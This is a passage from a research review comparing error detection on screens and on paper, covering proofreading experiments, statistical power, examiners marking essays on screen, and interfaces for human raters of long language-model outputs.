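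The experiment does make it unlikely that the gap grows at the rate in the 1987 table, where it increased by 10 points in 40 minutes. Another hour at that rate would have brought it to 28 points, but the typists' gap in their sixth hour was about 5 points.

The participants also read more slowly on the screen, at about 159 words a minute compared with 205 on paper. This gap was present in the first hour and did not change significantly over the day. Gould and Grischkowsky found no differences between the media in comfort, vision or body movements, which is surprising after six hours at a 1984 monitor.

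### An hour on a modern laptop

Köpper worried that the first experiment, at only 21 minutes, was so short that extra effort might have hidden a disadvantage of the laptop. An earlier study by Cushman gave some reason for this concern, as readers reported more visual fatigue with a CRT than with paper after 60 and 80 minutes, but not after 15, 30 or 45.

Experiment 2 therefore tripled the reading time to 63 minutes. Seventy-nine people read on the laptop and 79 on paper, nearly all of them students. They proofread 21 short stories containing the same kinds of errors as before, for three minutes each. The average score was about 12 per story on both media, with a difference of less than 0.01 standard deviations. Reading speed was also the same. Eyestrain rose by 5.4 points on the laptop and 3.5 on paper, but the laptop readers did not become more tired than the paper readers.

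Köpper's comparison is good evidence against a large gap over the whole session, but weaker evidence against a growing one, because it used only session averages and did not separate early stories from late ones. If a gap grows steadily from zero, the session average is only half the final gap. The average has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the laptop readers could have been as much as 0.6 standard deviations behind by the last story.

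Köpper's sessions of different lengths also help test whether a screen disadvantage grows with time. Laptop readers scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than paper readers in the 21-minute session, 0.08 higher in a 42-minute session and the same in the 63-minute session. A slowly growing disadvantage would produce this order, but so could chance, since each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.3. The readers with the dimmed laptop also don't fit the pattern, because they were 0.18 ahead of the paper readers after 42 minutes, the largest lead in any session.

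Muter and Maurutto describe a 1982 experiment that tested comprehension in a still longer session and on a much worse display. People read for two hours from a book or from videotex, an early system that showed text on a television screen. They read 28.5% more slowly on the screen, but comprehension did not differ. This result is not direct evidence about missed errors.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

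Wilkinson and Robinshaw's monitor showed light green letters on a darker green background. Köpper's laptop had black letters on white and was much sharper, so better image quality could explain why the gap was absent there. The typists' results are harder to explain this way, because they also read green letters, on a monitor with only 62 dots per inch. Reading speed is a rough measure of legibility, and both old monitors slowed people down by about 22% compared with paper. Perhaps green on green tires people in a way that affects accuracy but not speed. Finding out would take an experiment that varies both the monitor and the length of the session, and nobody has done one.

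Breaks may have helped the typists. If they proofread for 45 or 50 minutes of each hour, they had at least ten minutes for something else, and a rest could have closed any gap before the next period. That would explain why the gap didn't grow over the day. But each proofreading period was about as long as Wilkinson and Robinshaw's whole session. If the gap had grown within every hour as it did in 1987, the typists' average gap should have been about 7 points, but it was 3. Köpper's readers had much shorter pauses, about five minutes in total, and started each new story when they were ready. It is unclear whether a few seconds' rest every three minutes is enough to restore attention.

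The planted errors differed too. Gould and Grischkowsky used only misspellings, while Wilkinson and Robinshaw also used missing and extra spaces, which are easy to overlook on a coarse display. The kind of error can affect the size of the gap. In an experiment that Creed, Dennis and Newstead published in 1987, students proofread for 18 errors of three kinds on paper and on a green monitor. By Vitello's figures, when a wrong letter resembled the right one, they found an average of 4.2 errors on paper and 3.6 on the screen. When it looked quite different, they found about 5.1 on both. The gap was largest for syntax errors, at 4.8 on paper and 3.9 on the screen, so visibility can't fully explain it. The students also marked errors directly on the page on paper but with a joystick on the screen, which may have lowered their screen scores. These results concern the overall gap and don't explain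 why it should be four times as large after 40 minutes as at the start.

Vitello thinks unfamiliarity with computers may account for some of the lower accuracy on screens in the 1980s. If so, the gap should shrink during a session as people get used to the device, but practice did not significantly change it in Wilkinson and Robinshaw's experiment. Gould and Grischkowsky's typists probably had little experience of screens either.

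Motivation fits the details better. Proofreading for hours was close to the typists' ordinary work, and they may have kept up a steady standard out of habit. Wilkinson and Robinshaw's readers varied widely in age, and most had no experience of the task. If they found the green monitor unpleasant, they may have cared less about accuracy as the end approached, which would account for both the faster reading and the extra misses. Creed and colleagues also warned against explaining such gaps by the display alone when people's motivation and attitude to the screen could matter. None of the results described here include a direct measure of effort, so this explanation remains a guess.

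The typists used both media, so extra effort on the screen could also have hidden a gap between screen and paper, but they would have had to keep up that effort for six hours. In Köpper's Experiment 2, each reader used only one medium, and there was still no gap.

Chance may also have contributed. Each reader in the 1987 experiment came across only 15 to 20 errors in ten minutes. Even with two periods per medium and equally skilled readers, the gap in each block has a margin of error of about 4 points. An increase from 3 points to 13 is more than chance would usually produce, but the true increase could easily be half as large. It has appeared in only one experiment, on a kind of monitor that nobody uses now, so it is a poor basis for predicting results on a modern screen.

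### From long sessions to long documents

A person who spends an hour rating short answers on a laptop is in much the same position as Köpper's readers, who read about 11,000 words in 21 separate pieces. For surface errors, there is little reason to expect printing the answers to help more at the end of the hour than at the beginning. For sessions longer than an hour, the only evidence on missed errors comes from the typists. Their results are reassuring because modern screens are much easier to read than theirs, but they were looking only for misspellings.

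Proofreading one long document is a different task from proofreading a series of short texts, even if both take the same time. Köpper's readers began a new story every three minutes and could forget the previous one, because the stories did not have to agree with each other. Someone checking a 20-page report has to remember more with each page.

The two older experiments used longer texts. In one 50-minute period, Wilkinson and Robinshaw's readers covered roughly 7,000 words on the screen and 9,000 on paper, the length of a substantial report, and the typists read about as much in an hour. But in all three experiments, readers could find the planted errors without remembering an earlier page. The comprehension studies do not settle the question for long documents either, because Delgado and colleagues counted any text of at least 1,000 words as long.

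## Three later experiments in which readers caught fewer errors on screen

Köpper's readers caught as many errors on modern screens as on paper, even in an hour-long session. Vitello found only three other experiments since 2000 that compared the two media for proofreading, each by a different team. In all three, people caught significantly fewer errors on screen. In the two with available averages, the gaps were about 10 and 12 percentage points, larger than in most of the experiments on old monitors.

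Each experiment has a weakness that could have produced part of its gap. The weaknesses differ, so no single one explains all three results.

### Pen marks and tracked changes

In 2008, Wharton-Michael published an experiment with 42 university students on each medium, most of them studying journalism. They corrected newspaper articles of about 550 words and had eight minutes for each. Every article contained 17 errors, including misspellings, repeated words, and mistakes in grammar, punctuation and formatting. According to Vitello, the students caught an average of 9.77 errors (57%) on paper and 7.78 (46%) on screen. The gap was about 0.8 standard deviations.

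Most of the gap came from an article about smoking, in which students caught on average 10.54 errors on paper and 7.33 on screen. In the other article, about the music-sharing service Napster, they caught 9.01 on paper and 8.25 on screen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The size of the gap differed significantly between the articles, but two articles are too few to show why. The reason could be the topic, the difficulty of the prose or the particular errors in each article.

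The students also recorded errors differently on the two media, with a pen on paper and with tracked changes in Microsoft Word on screen. A correction in Word takes several steps, so some students may have noticed errors without recording them, and the colored insertions and deletions can make a line harder to read. But the students used tracked changes for both articles, so this should have lowered their on-screen scores on both by a similar amount. It does not explain why the gap was four times as large on one article as on the other.

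Wright and Lickorish tested the effect of the marking method in 1983. Their participants, who came from a research panel and had a mean age of 45, proofread articles of about 1,500 words on paper and on an Apple II, an early home computer. Each article contained 39 errors. When reading from the computer, half noted errors on the screen and half on a separate sheet of paper.

| Where people noted errors from the screen | Errors missed, paper | Errors missed, screen | Gap |
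|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen | 6.75 | 7.54 | 0.79, not significant |
| On a separate sheet | 7.19 | 8.13 | 0.94, significant |

Vitello lists the marking method among the factors that may change the effect of the medium because only one of these gaps was significant, but the gaps are nearly the same size. If marking on a screen were the problem, the people who did it should have had the larger gap. However, the separate sheet may also have caused trouble, since people had to look away from the text to write.

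Creed and colleagues' first experiment from 1987 provides another check, because it included photographs of the screen. Its 30 students marked errors by hand on ordinary print and on the photographs, and used a joystick on the screen. On average, they found 4.8 errors of each of the three kinds in print, 4.5 in the photographs and 4.3 on the screen. Because the photographs looked like the screen but were marked by hand, the look of the text accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.5 difference between print and screen. That leaves at most 0.2 for the joystick, and this remaining difference was not significant.

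An awkward way of marking errors may widen the gap between screen and paper, but it is probably not the main reason for the conflicting results across the review. Paper had a clear advantage in only four of the 19 accuracy experiments in which participants reported errors aloud on both media. It had an advantage in at least some comparisons in four of the five experiments in which they marked errors differently on the two media. But the IBM and Düsseldorf laboratories ran 15 of the 19 experiments with spoken reports. Among the other laboratories' experiments, paper did better in three of the four with spoken reports and in all four with different marking methods.

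### Semantic errors on a tablet

Shibata and colleagues avoided the marking problem in their 2015 experiment. Twenty-four Japanese adults, aged 23 to 40, read newspaper columns on paper and on an iPad. They reported each error by reading aloud the words around it. They could make notes on either medium with the same pen, because the researchers covered the iPad with a transparent film.

Each column filled one page of about 660 Japanese characters and contained five semantic errors, such as "increased" in place of "decreased". Readers had up to four minutes per page. By Vitello's reading of the graph, they caught about 60% of the errors on paper and 50% on the tablet, and took about the same time on both.

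Each person read two pages on each medium, so the gap amounts to about one error out of ten. The margin of error is around 8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 18 points. Participants felt they concentrated better and tired less on paper, but they did not report finding significantly more errors there.

The researchers thought touch might be the reason. One of them had noticed that when he read academic papers on an iPad, touching the screen moved or zoomed the page, so he had to stop pointing at the text. Video recordings showed that participants pointed at words and ran a finger or pen along the lines more often on paper than on the tablet. On paper they did each about once a minute. People who touched the text more also caught more errors, with a correlation of 0.45. With 24 participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72. Careful readers may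 also simply point more.

A second experiment tested touch more directly. The same 24 people proofread six new pages, all on paper, under three rules:

- They could not touch the page once it was in position.
- They could touch the page but not write on it.
- They could touch the page and write on it.

Readers caught significantly fewer errors when they could not touch the page. Allowing them to write as well made no further difference. One participant said that pointing helped them compare a passage about China with another about Japan. Readers can keep a finger on one passage while they check another, which could be especially useful for finding contradictions.

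This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers decided when each reader could touch the page. But the rule against touching it also stopped readers from holding the page, tilting it or bringing it closer, and those who usually point had to keep suppressing a habit. One reader compared the experience to looking at a bulletin board. Everyone tried all three conditions and could have guessed which one the researchers expected to be worst.

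The main weakness of the first experiment is that the reading app treated some touches as commands. A page expanded by accident during one participant's training, and the participant was careful not to touch the screen afterwards. Only half of the participants owned a touchscreen device. The researchers point out that users can switch such gestures off. The result may therefore reflect that app more than screens in general. On an ordinary computer, someone can follow a line with the mouse pointer without moving the text.

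Vitello doubts that touch explains the wider set of results, noting that Köpper restricted touching on both the iPad and paper and that the iPad readers still did well. But the touch explanation predicts this, since neither group could benefit from touching the text. Other experiments fit the explanation less well. Ziefle asked people not to move the printed pages, and Creed and colleagues fixed theirs in a wooden frame, but readers still did better on paper. IBM's readers could usually handle their pages freely, yet they seldom caught significantly more errors on paper than on screen. These experiments used mostly surface errors, so touch could still matter for errors of meaning.

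### Whether some errors are harder to find on a screen

Shibata's result and the many results with misspellings could both be right if screens mainly make semantic errors harder to detect. Gujar and colleagues' 1998 experiment is the closest thing to a second test of this. They replaced 20 words in each encyclopedia article with rhyming ones, such as "fake" for "cake". According to *Cool stuff and UX resources*, a newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International, this forced people to read for meaning. Participants proofread from two monitors and from paper in several kinds of frame, and the number of errors they found did not differ significantly.

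Only ten people took part, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large gap. The errors were also easier to catch than Shibata's in one respect. "Fake" is an adjective and "cake" is a noun, so the wrong word often breaks the grammar of its sentence, and a reader can notice it without remembering anything from the rest of the page.

Experiments that mixed several kinds of error do not show a consistent pattern either. In Creed and colleagues' first experiment, the gap between print and screen was largest for wrong letters that looked like the right ones. Readers found an average of 4.8 of these errors in print and 3.8 on screen. For syntax errors, the gap was only 0.2. In their second experiment, syntax errors had the largest gap. If one kind of error were especially hard to see on those monitors, it should have had the largest gap both times.

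Seibel (1988), in *Analysis of errors located by business students in hardcopy versus softcopy documents*, also found no connection between the medium and the types of error people caught. In this master's thesis, 61 high school students proofread a letter, a report and a memo on both media and found the same number of errors on each. But because they read the same three documents twice, students who remembered an error from the first reading could find it again on either medium, which would make the results look more alike.

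There is therefore very little evidence on semantic errors. The direct evidence comes from Shibata's 24 readers, who looked for ten errors on each medium. Every text fitted on one page, so nobody had to notice that a figure contradicted another one several pages earlier. Scrolling should matter most for errors of that kind.

### A screen group recruited later

In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016) set out to compare age groups. Thirty-one younger adults (mean age 20) and 31 older adults (mean age 78) proofread two short passages on paper, with three minutes to circle the errors in each. Each passage had 16 errors in about 236 words, including misspellings, wrong tenses and homophones such as "piece" for "peace". The two groups did about equally well.

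The researchers then wondered whether paper had put the younger adults at a disadvantage, since they might be more used to screens. They had another 31 young adults do the same task on a computer. This group caught significantly fewer errors than the young adults who had used paper (p = .03). Based on the published statistics, the gap was about 0.56 standard deviations, or perhaps one and a half errors per passage.

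Hargis and colleagues describe this comparison in a single paragraph. They do not give the screen group's average score or explain how its members marked errors, so the problem with Wharton-Michael's experiment may apply to theirs too. They also recruited the two groups at different times instead of randomly assigning people to a medium, so the later group may have been less skilled or motivated from the start.

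The experiment is unusual because people estimated their own proofreading accuracy. Across both age groups, readers on paper expected to find 65% of the errors and afterwards believed they had found 66%, but they had found only 53%. Even after reading the passage, they evidently had little idea how much they had missed.

The screen group's estimates were about as accurate as those of the young adults on paper (p = .65). Vitello takes this to mean that people perceived no difference in their performance, but it could mean that they did perceive one. If the screen readers found fewer errors and overestimated by the same amount, they must have given lower estimates. The measure also seems to count underestimates as mistakes, because its average on paper was more than 20 points even though people overestimated by only 11 or 12 points on average. The result therefore can't show whether proofreaders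 become more overconfident on a screen, as some students did when learning from texts.

### The count of 26 experiments

Vitello concludes that the evidence does not support making paper the default for proofreading, especially with the good screens now in use. More experiments failed to find a significant difference in accuracy than found one. The table separates her results by laboratory:

| Result for accuracy | IBM | Düsseldorf | Eight other teams | Total |
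|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Paper better | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Paper better in some comparisons only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Screen better than badly printed paper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy not tested | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two laboratories produced 14 of the 15 results that showed no significant difference. Among the other eight teams, only Gujar's found no advantage for paper in any comparison. A count of teams therefore looks much less favorable to screens than a count of experiments. Vitello noticed that IBM's results differed from most others of the period, but could not find the reason. IBM's methods were sensitive enough to detect differences in reading speed.

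Selective publication may be part of the explanation. A laboratory that runs a long series of experiments can publish its null results along with the rest, while a team with a single null result may never get it into a journal. Vitello included only peer-reviewed articles, so her count omits Seibel's thesis. If other null results also never reached a journal, the eight smaller teams' results make screens look worse than they are.

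*Proof-Reading on Paper and Screens* (1993), the one eligible article that Vitello could not obtain, compared novice computer users with people who had significant proofreading experience. The experienced group did better on screen, but the two groups did equally well on paper. Unfamiliarity with computers may therefore have lowered some early screen scores, but it is less likely to explain the lower screen scores of students in 2008 or 2016.

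### Sample size and statistical power

Vitello argues that if the screen itself were the main cause of missed errors, most experiments should have found a disadvantage for reading on screen. This would be true if the experiments were large enough to detect one, but most had around 20 people on each medium.

An experiment's power is its chance of producing a significant result when a gap of a given size really exists. The true gap for proofreading is unknown, but the average gap in comprehension, 0.21 standard deviations, is a reasonable size to test against. For an experiment in which each person reads on only one medium, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

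n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ g²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. With g = 0.21, n is 356 people per group, more than four times as many as in the largest experiment in the review. The power is only 23% with 68 people per group, about the size of Köpper's first experiment, and about 10% with 20 per group.

Many of the experiments had the same people read on both media, which requires fewer participants. If people's scores on the two media have a correlation of 0.7, an experiment with a little over 100 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but one with 20 people would have only about a 20% chance. IBM's readers also had few errors to find, so their scores were noisy and the correlation may well have been lower.

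A constant gap of 0.21 would therefore produce a significant result in between one in ten and one in four of these experiments, or about three to six of the 25 that measured accuracy. Paper had a clear advantage in five. The mixed record is consistent with a small, constant disadvantage for screens, although a gap that varies between tasks could produce the same count.

It fits less well with no gap at all. If the medium never mattered, chance would produce a significant advantage for paper in about one experiment out of 40, so 25 experiments would produce fewer than one such result on average. Selective publication could explain some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

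Low power also makes the significant results misleading. With 31 people per group, a gap has to exceed about 0.51 standard deviations to be significant, and Hargis and colleagues' gap of 0.56 is barely above that. If the true gap were 0.21, an experiment of that size could find a significant result only by greatly overestimating the gap. The large gaps in the three later experiments are therefore poor estimates of how many more errors people usually miss because they are reading on a screen.

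The averages are more informative than the count. Vitello's appendix has usable detection rates or error counts for 19 experiments. A rough calculation, excluding the deliberately bad print, puts the median gap at about three percentage points in favor of paper. This calculation weights small and large experiments equally, and 17 of the 19 used CRT monitors. A proper meta-analysis would weight the results by their precision and account for several of them coming from the same laboratory.

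Köpper's four experiments deserve the most weight for surface errors on modern screens. Together they had about 275 people on each medium, and the people reading on screen scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on average, with a margin of error of about 0.17. A screen disadvantage as large as 0.21 is therefore unlikely. This supports Vitello's advice for checking spelling and grammar, although her count of significant results is a weak argument for it. The little evidence on semantic errors favors paper.

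Vitello repeated her literature search in 2022 and found nothing newer than the experiment with the later screen group, and there seems to have been no comparable experiment since. Participants rarely made corrections as they would at work, and in nearly all the experiments they did not use search, zoom or spell checkers, which are advantages of working on screen. Vitello recommends exploring such tools instead of trying to make screens more like paper.

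A gap of three points is also small compared with what a second reader could add. If one person catches 70% of the errors on screen, printing the text might raise that to 73%. Two people who each catch 70% would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated. In practice they would miss many of the same difficult errors, but adding a second reader would probably still help more than printing the text.

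## Examiners marking long essays on screen and on paper

People in the proofreading experiments knew they were looking for errors. An examiner has to judge an essay's overall quality, as someone rating a model's output does, and errors are only part of that judgement. Examiners are also the closest studied case of trained people scoring long texts both on screen and on paper. When exam boards began to scan handwritten answers and send the images to examiners' computers, they wanted to know whether candidates would still get the same marks.

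In the UK, the exam board Pearson Edexcel introduced on-screen marking in 2003, and *Review of literature on item-level marking research* (2014) found that all boards had since adopted it to some degree. Marking essays on screen was more contentious. *Board baulks at on-screen essay marking* (Tes, 2008) reports that AQA, the largest board, refused to let examiners mark English on screen for the GCSE, the exam pupils in England take at 16. Hong Kong went further than the UK and moved marking for its whole public examination system to screens. The Hong Kong Examinations and Assessment Authority (2015) reported appointing over 4,000 markers a year for about a million scripts.

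### Two experiments at Cambridge

Cambridge Assessment, the University of Cambridge's exam organisation, ran the most careful comparisons. In the first, *An investigation into marker reliability and some qualitative aspects of on-screen marking* (Johnson and Nádas, 2009), 12 examiners each marked the same 180 GCSE English Literature essays, 90 on paper and 90 on screen. The essays averaged about 570 words and were marked out of 30. Half the examiners marked one set of 90 on paper, and the other half marked that set on screen. The researchers also varied which medium came first.

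To set a reference mark for judging accuracy, the two most senior examiners for the exam paper re-marked all 180 essays on paper, without seeing the original marks, and agreed on a mark for each. Cambridge Assessment's *Essay Marking on Screen* reports that the 12 examiners averaged 21.62 marks on paper and 21.73 on screen, slightly harsher than the reference by 0.45 and 0.34 marks respectively. Only one examiner marked significantly differently on the two media, and his screen marks were closer to the reference. The fuller statistical analysis in *Marking Essays on Screen* (2010), by Johnson, Nádas and Bell, also found no systematic effect of the medium.

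Shiell, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Extended essay marking on screen*, repeated the experiment with longer essays to check whether examiners had coped on screen only because the first essays were short. The 180 essays on American history came from A-level, the exam taken at 18. They averaged about 900 words, or five handwritten pages, and were marked out of 60. Twelve examiners with an average of 17 years' experience marked them in the same balanced design, and the principal examiner supplied the reference marks, again on paper.

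The examiners' marks differed from the reference marks by an average of 5.82 on paper and 5.74 on screen. The margin of error for this difference, estimated from the published statistics, is about 0.35 marks, so any loss of accuracy on screen was probably less than a third of a mark. The examiners were more lenient on screen by 0.44 marks out of 60, which was barely statistically significant. *Extended Essay Marking on Screen* (Johnson, Hopkin and colleagues, 2012) calls this effect negligible. Differences between examiners accounted for roughly 100 times as much of the variation in leniency as the medium did.

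These margins of error apply to the 12 examiners who took part. They could be wider for examiners in general, because 12 is a small sample and some people may adapt to a screen less well than others.

Other studies in the UK were nearly as reassuring. In Shaw's *Marking essays on screen* (2008), ten examiners marked 200 scripts by pupils aged about 14, with writing tasks of about 250 words. The average correlation between examiners' total marks was 0.81 on paper and 0.79 on screen, not a significant difference. A 2008 study by Fowles may be the exception. Johnson and Nádas report that it found marks correlated significantly less well when examiners re-marked essays on screen than when they re-marked them on paper, but Shiell and colleagues list it among four studies that found a negligible effect on accuracy. Both descriptions could be right, since a drop in correlation can be statistically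 significant and still small.

### Re-marking in Hong Kong

David Coniam compared on-screen and paper marking in Hong Kong's 2007 public English exam. In *A comparison of onscreen and paper-based marking* (2009), 30 examiners each took 100 essays they had marked on screen and marked them again on paper nine months later. The essays were about 250 words long and were marked out of 24. The examiners knew that the batch would include some essays they had seen before, but not that they had marked all of them.

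*Examining Negative Attitudes Toward Onscreen Marking in Hong Kong* (Coniam, 2009) compares the marks each examiner gave the same essay on screen and on paper, since there was no separate reference mark. Candidates could choose between two questions. Marks for one averaged 11.48 on screen and 11.41 on paper, and marks for the other averaged 13.35 and 13.38. Across all 3,000 scripts, the average was 12.85 in both media. Of the 26 examiners who commented in detail on the new system, 16 were mostly negative and 8 mostly positive. The correlation between screen and paper marks was 0.87 in both groups, and examiners who disliked marking on screen were no harsher or more erratic.

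| | GCSE English Literature | A-level History | Hong Kong English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Scripts | 180 | 180 | 3,000 |
| Approximate length in words | 570 | 900 | 250 |
| Order of media | balanced | balanced | screen always first |
| Compared with | mark agreed by two senior examiners | principal examiner's mark | examiner's own earlier mark |
| Average mark on screen minus paper | +0.11 out of 30 | +0.45 out of 60 | 0.00 out of 24 |

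The Hong Kong design is weaker than the Cambridge one because every examiner marked on screen first. The screen marks also counted towards real results, while the paper marks were for research. If examiners mark more harshly or leniently outside a live exam, that could have cancelled an effect of the medium. Nobody re-marked the essays on screen, so we can't tell whether two readings on the same medium would have agreed more closely than the 0.87 correlation between screen and paper marks. With that correlation, an examiner's two marks for an essay would typically differ by about two points out of 24.

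The live setting is also an advantage, because this is the only one of the three experiments in which examiners used the screen under real working conditions. *The Comparability of Marking on Screen and on Paper* (2011) repeated the procedure with 14 examiners in Liberal Studies, another school subject, and again found no effect of the medium. It used the same order, so it has the same weakness.

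Two more recent studies examine different questions. In Pearson's *Digital Assessment Research* (2024), markers scored handwritten and typed versions of the same answers and consistency was high, but the study compared handwriting with typing, not paper with screens. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* compares the usual single examiner with methods that combine several people's judgements. It starts from the problem that a student could get a different result from a different marker, which exists both on paper and on screen.

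### How examiners read on screen

Examiners gave nearly the same marks on screen as on paper, but they read the essays differently. Johnson and Nádas watched six examiners, who moved back and forth through an essay on paper but read almost straight through on screen (p = .04). Several said that an overview of the whole essay made them more confident in their marking, and that this was harder to get on screen. In the History experiment, the four examiners observed also turned back less on screen and touched or pointed at the text less.

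Examiners also compare essays with each other to keep their marking consistent. In interviews, half of the History examiners said they were less willing to return to an earlier essay on screen because finding it took too much clicking. The observations do not clearly support this, since the four examiners observed rarely looked at other essays in either medium.

Johnson and Nádas also tested examiners' memory for location by interrupting five of them and asking where in the essay they had made their first two annotations. On paper, all five remembered the right page for at least one annotation, but on screen only two did. This fits the idea that readers form a weaker mental map of a text when they scroll, although five people are too few to establish it.

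The experiments differ most on annotation. The GCSE software offered ten kinds of annotation, and examiners used these about as often on screen as on paper (18.6 and 19.5 times per essay). On paper they also wrote nearly four margin comments per essay, many of them tentative, such as a note that a point could be clearer. The History examiners made 35 annotations per essay on paper and 6 on screen. Much of that gap came from underlining, lines in the margin and ticks. Excluding these, and counting only the kinds available in both media, examiners made about four annotations per essay both on screen and on paper.

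In both experiments, examiners reported a higher overall workload on screen in a standard questionnaire. For the GCSE examiners, who had never marked on screen before, the main source was frustration, which eased as they got used to the software. The History examiners mentioned physical demands and tiredness, especially from looking at the screen. Shaw's examiners found scrolling slow and distracting, and said it was harder to get a sense of an essay's overall meaning. Most still believed they had given about the same marks as they would have on paper.

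Johnson and Nádas conclude that examiners worked harder on screen to reach the same standard, and that they had enough spare mental capacity to do so. Some examiners did change their methods. One saved remarks that would have gone in the margin for the final comment, which therefore mattered more in deciding the mark. But the questionnaire only weakly supports the claim of extra effort, because the GCSE examiners' ratings of effort and mental demand did not differ significantly between the media. Alternatively, turning back and annotating may be useful habits that seldom change a mark. The History examiners made five sixths fewer annotations on screen without becoming less accurate.

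If spare capacity is the explanation, accuracy should fall once essays are long enough or the workload heavy enough. It did not fall when essay length increased from 570 words to 900. But even the longer essays would have counted as short texts in Delgado and colleagues' meta-analysis, and both Cambridge experiments gave examiners generous time and fewer essays than a live exam would.

### Why equal marks can hide missed errors

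Examiners can agree on an essay's mark but differ in how many of its errors they detect. Suppose a history essay has a clear argument and uses evidence well but contains five wrong dates. One examiner notices four of the dates and gives the essay 41 out of 60, while another notices one and gives it 42. Their marks are close, but their detection rates are 80% and 20%. The GCSE mark scheme divided its 30 marks into seven bands, so an error that did not move an essay into a lower band could reduce its mark by a few points at most.

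The usual measure of accuracy, the average distance between examiners' marks and the reference marks, is particularly insensitive to missed errors. Suppose that every History examiner missed one more error per essay on screen than on paper, and that each error they noticed lowered the mark by one. Marks on screen would be one mark too high on average. But the examiners' marks were already scattered around the reference marks with a standard deviation of more than 7, so the average distance would grow by only about 0.05 marks. The experiment's margin of error was seven times as large, so its finding of equal accuracy is very weak evidence that examiners noticed as many errors on screen as on paper.

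Average marks are a better guide to missed errors, because an examiner who overlooks errors should be too lenient. In the History experiment, a shift of one full mark would have been easy to detect. The shift was 0.44 marks toward leniency, or about one extra missed error in every two essays if each error meant a one-mark deduction. This is a very speculative reading of a small effect that was barely significant. The shift was even smaller in the GCSE experiment and absent in Hong Kong, and examiners can be lenient for many other reasons.

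Examiners may miss more errors in one medium even if their average marks are the same on screen and on paper. They give credit for good points as well as taking marks off for mistakes, so an examiner who reads less carefully and misses one good point and one mistake may still give the same mark. Comparing that mark with a reference mark can't reveal the missed error, because the reference mark is also an overall judgement by someone who may have missed the same error.

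The researchers in these experiments did not plant errors in the essays or count the errors that examiners noticed. The closest they came was an analysis, in the GCSE experiment, of which qualities influenced the marks. Senior examiners identified 21 qualities, such as insight into characters' motivation, and rated 106 of the essays on each. The researchers found that none of these qualities affected marks differently on screen and on paper. This suggests that examiners valued the same things on both, but an examiner who values accuracy equally on both can still overlook more errors on one of them.

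Cambridge Assessment nevertheless concludes from the equal marks that reading on screen did not affect examiners' comprehension. This conclusion goes too far, for the same reason. Shaw was more careful, warning that close agreement between marks could hide differences in what examiners were assessing.

### Examiners and raters of model outputs

Examiners and people who rate model outputs both apply written criteria to long texts, often under pressure to finish many of them. The examiners' results are encouraging for overall scores given on screen, so a developer who only needs the average quality of many answers of a few hundred words has little reason to print them.

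Exam boards train and check their markers more carefully than this comparison may suggest, though. The History examiners spent two days learning the software and standardising their marking, which means practising on sample essays until they all apply the same standard. Coniam describes how would-be markers in Hong Kong study scripts with agreed grades, then must mark others accurately enough to qualify. In the 2007 English exam there, two people marked every script, and a third marked it if they differed by five marks or more. Researchers in both the GCSE and Hong Kong experiments also chose examiners with good marking records, so the participants were better than average. Raters with less training and supervision might cope less well with an awkward screen.

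Examiners also mark many answers to the same question, so they soon learn which mistakes to expect. Someone who rates a model's answer about tax law and then one about a drug's side effects doesn't have this advantage.

Exam-style monitoring also measures agreement on marks, so it would not necessarily reveal missed errors. If a developer checked raters by comparing their scores with an expert's, a rater could overlook a wrong figure on the third page and still pass by giving a score close to the expert's.

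## People rating long model outputs on screen

No published experiment seems to have compared paper with a screen for people who rate or check language model outputs, so any claim that the screen makes these raters miss errors is an inference from other tasks. However, researchers have measured how many errors raters miss in long outputs. Several have also described their rating interfaces, the on-screen tools in which people read and score outputs, so the conditions of rating work can be compared with those of the reading experiments.

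### What raters see

Raters who compare two long outputs often see them side by side. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) presents a tool for judging deep research agents, AI systems that search the web and write a report on what they find. A user types a question, and the tool shows two anonymous reports next to each other, along with the steps each agent took. The user picks one report, a tie, or "both are bad", and can highlight passages to approve or disapprove of them. In a trial with 176 questions, 17 students and researchers highlighted 593 passages, fewer than two per report, mostly to approve of them. It is therefore hard to tell from their votes which errors they noticed.

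*PaperOrchestra* (2026) used the same layout for whole research papers written by AI. Raters had to read both manuscripts in full before judging overall quality, and the researchers told them not to decide on length alone. This layout gives each text half the window, so raters may have to scroll as much as twice as far as they would for a document shown alone.

Other tools divide up the material. In a trial of the translation-rating tool described in *Pearmut* (2026), annotators saw one document of three texts per screen. They clicked on the start and end of each error, labeled it minor or major, and scored each translation with a slider. For *MemTrace* (2026), annotators traced errors through records of how an AI system had stored and used information. The average record had about 2,260 items and 3,610 links between them, so a printout would be of little use, and the tool showed only the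 parts relevant to each step.

Raters' pay and time vary widely. *Real-World Summarization* spent nearly £800, including pilots, to have two people check each of 496 pairs of a highlight and its source. That is about 80 pence per check, so a rater who spent five minutes on each would earn less than £10 an hour. Other studies pay experts by the hour, which gives them less reason to hurry.

### Judging summaries clause by clause

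*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of 150 words or more. Only 44 had people evaluate the summaries, and most of those asked for one judgement of each whole summary. Twenty papers mentioned that such evaluation was slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because the summaries and their sources were long.

Krishna and colleagues tried splitting each summary into clauses and asking whether the source supported each one. If the source supports 18 of 20 clauses, the summary scores 90%. They tested this on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, the stories about 5,200, and the articles about 3,100. Three people judged each summary. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation of their scores averaged 7.8 when they judged clauses and 14.0 when they judged whole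 summaries.

This shows that raters agreed more, but not necessarily that they found more errors. An average of many yes-or-no judgements varies less than a single overall impression, and raters who all miss the same error still agree with each other. Krishna and colleagues also found that checking a random half of the clauses produced much the same ranking of the summaries. That would save time when errors are common, but if a summary contains only one error, a rater who checks half the clauses has an even chance of never reading it.

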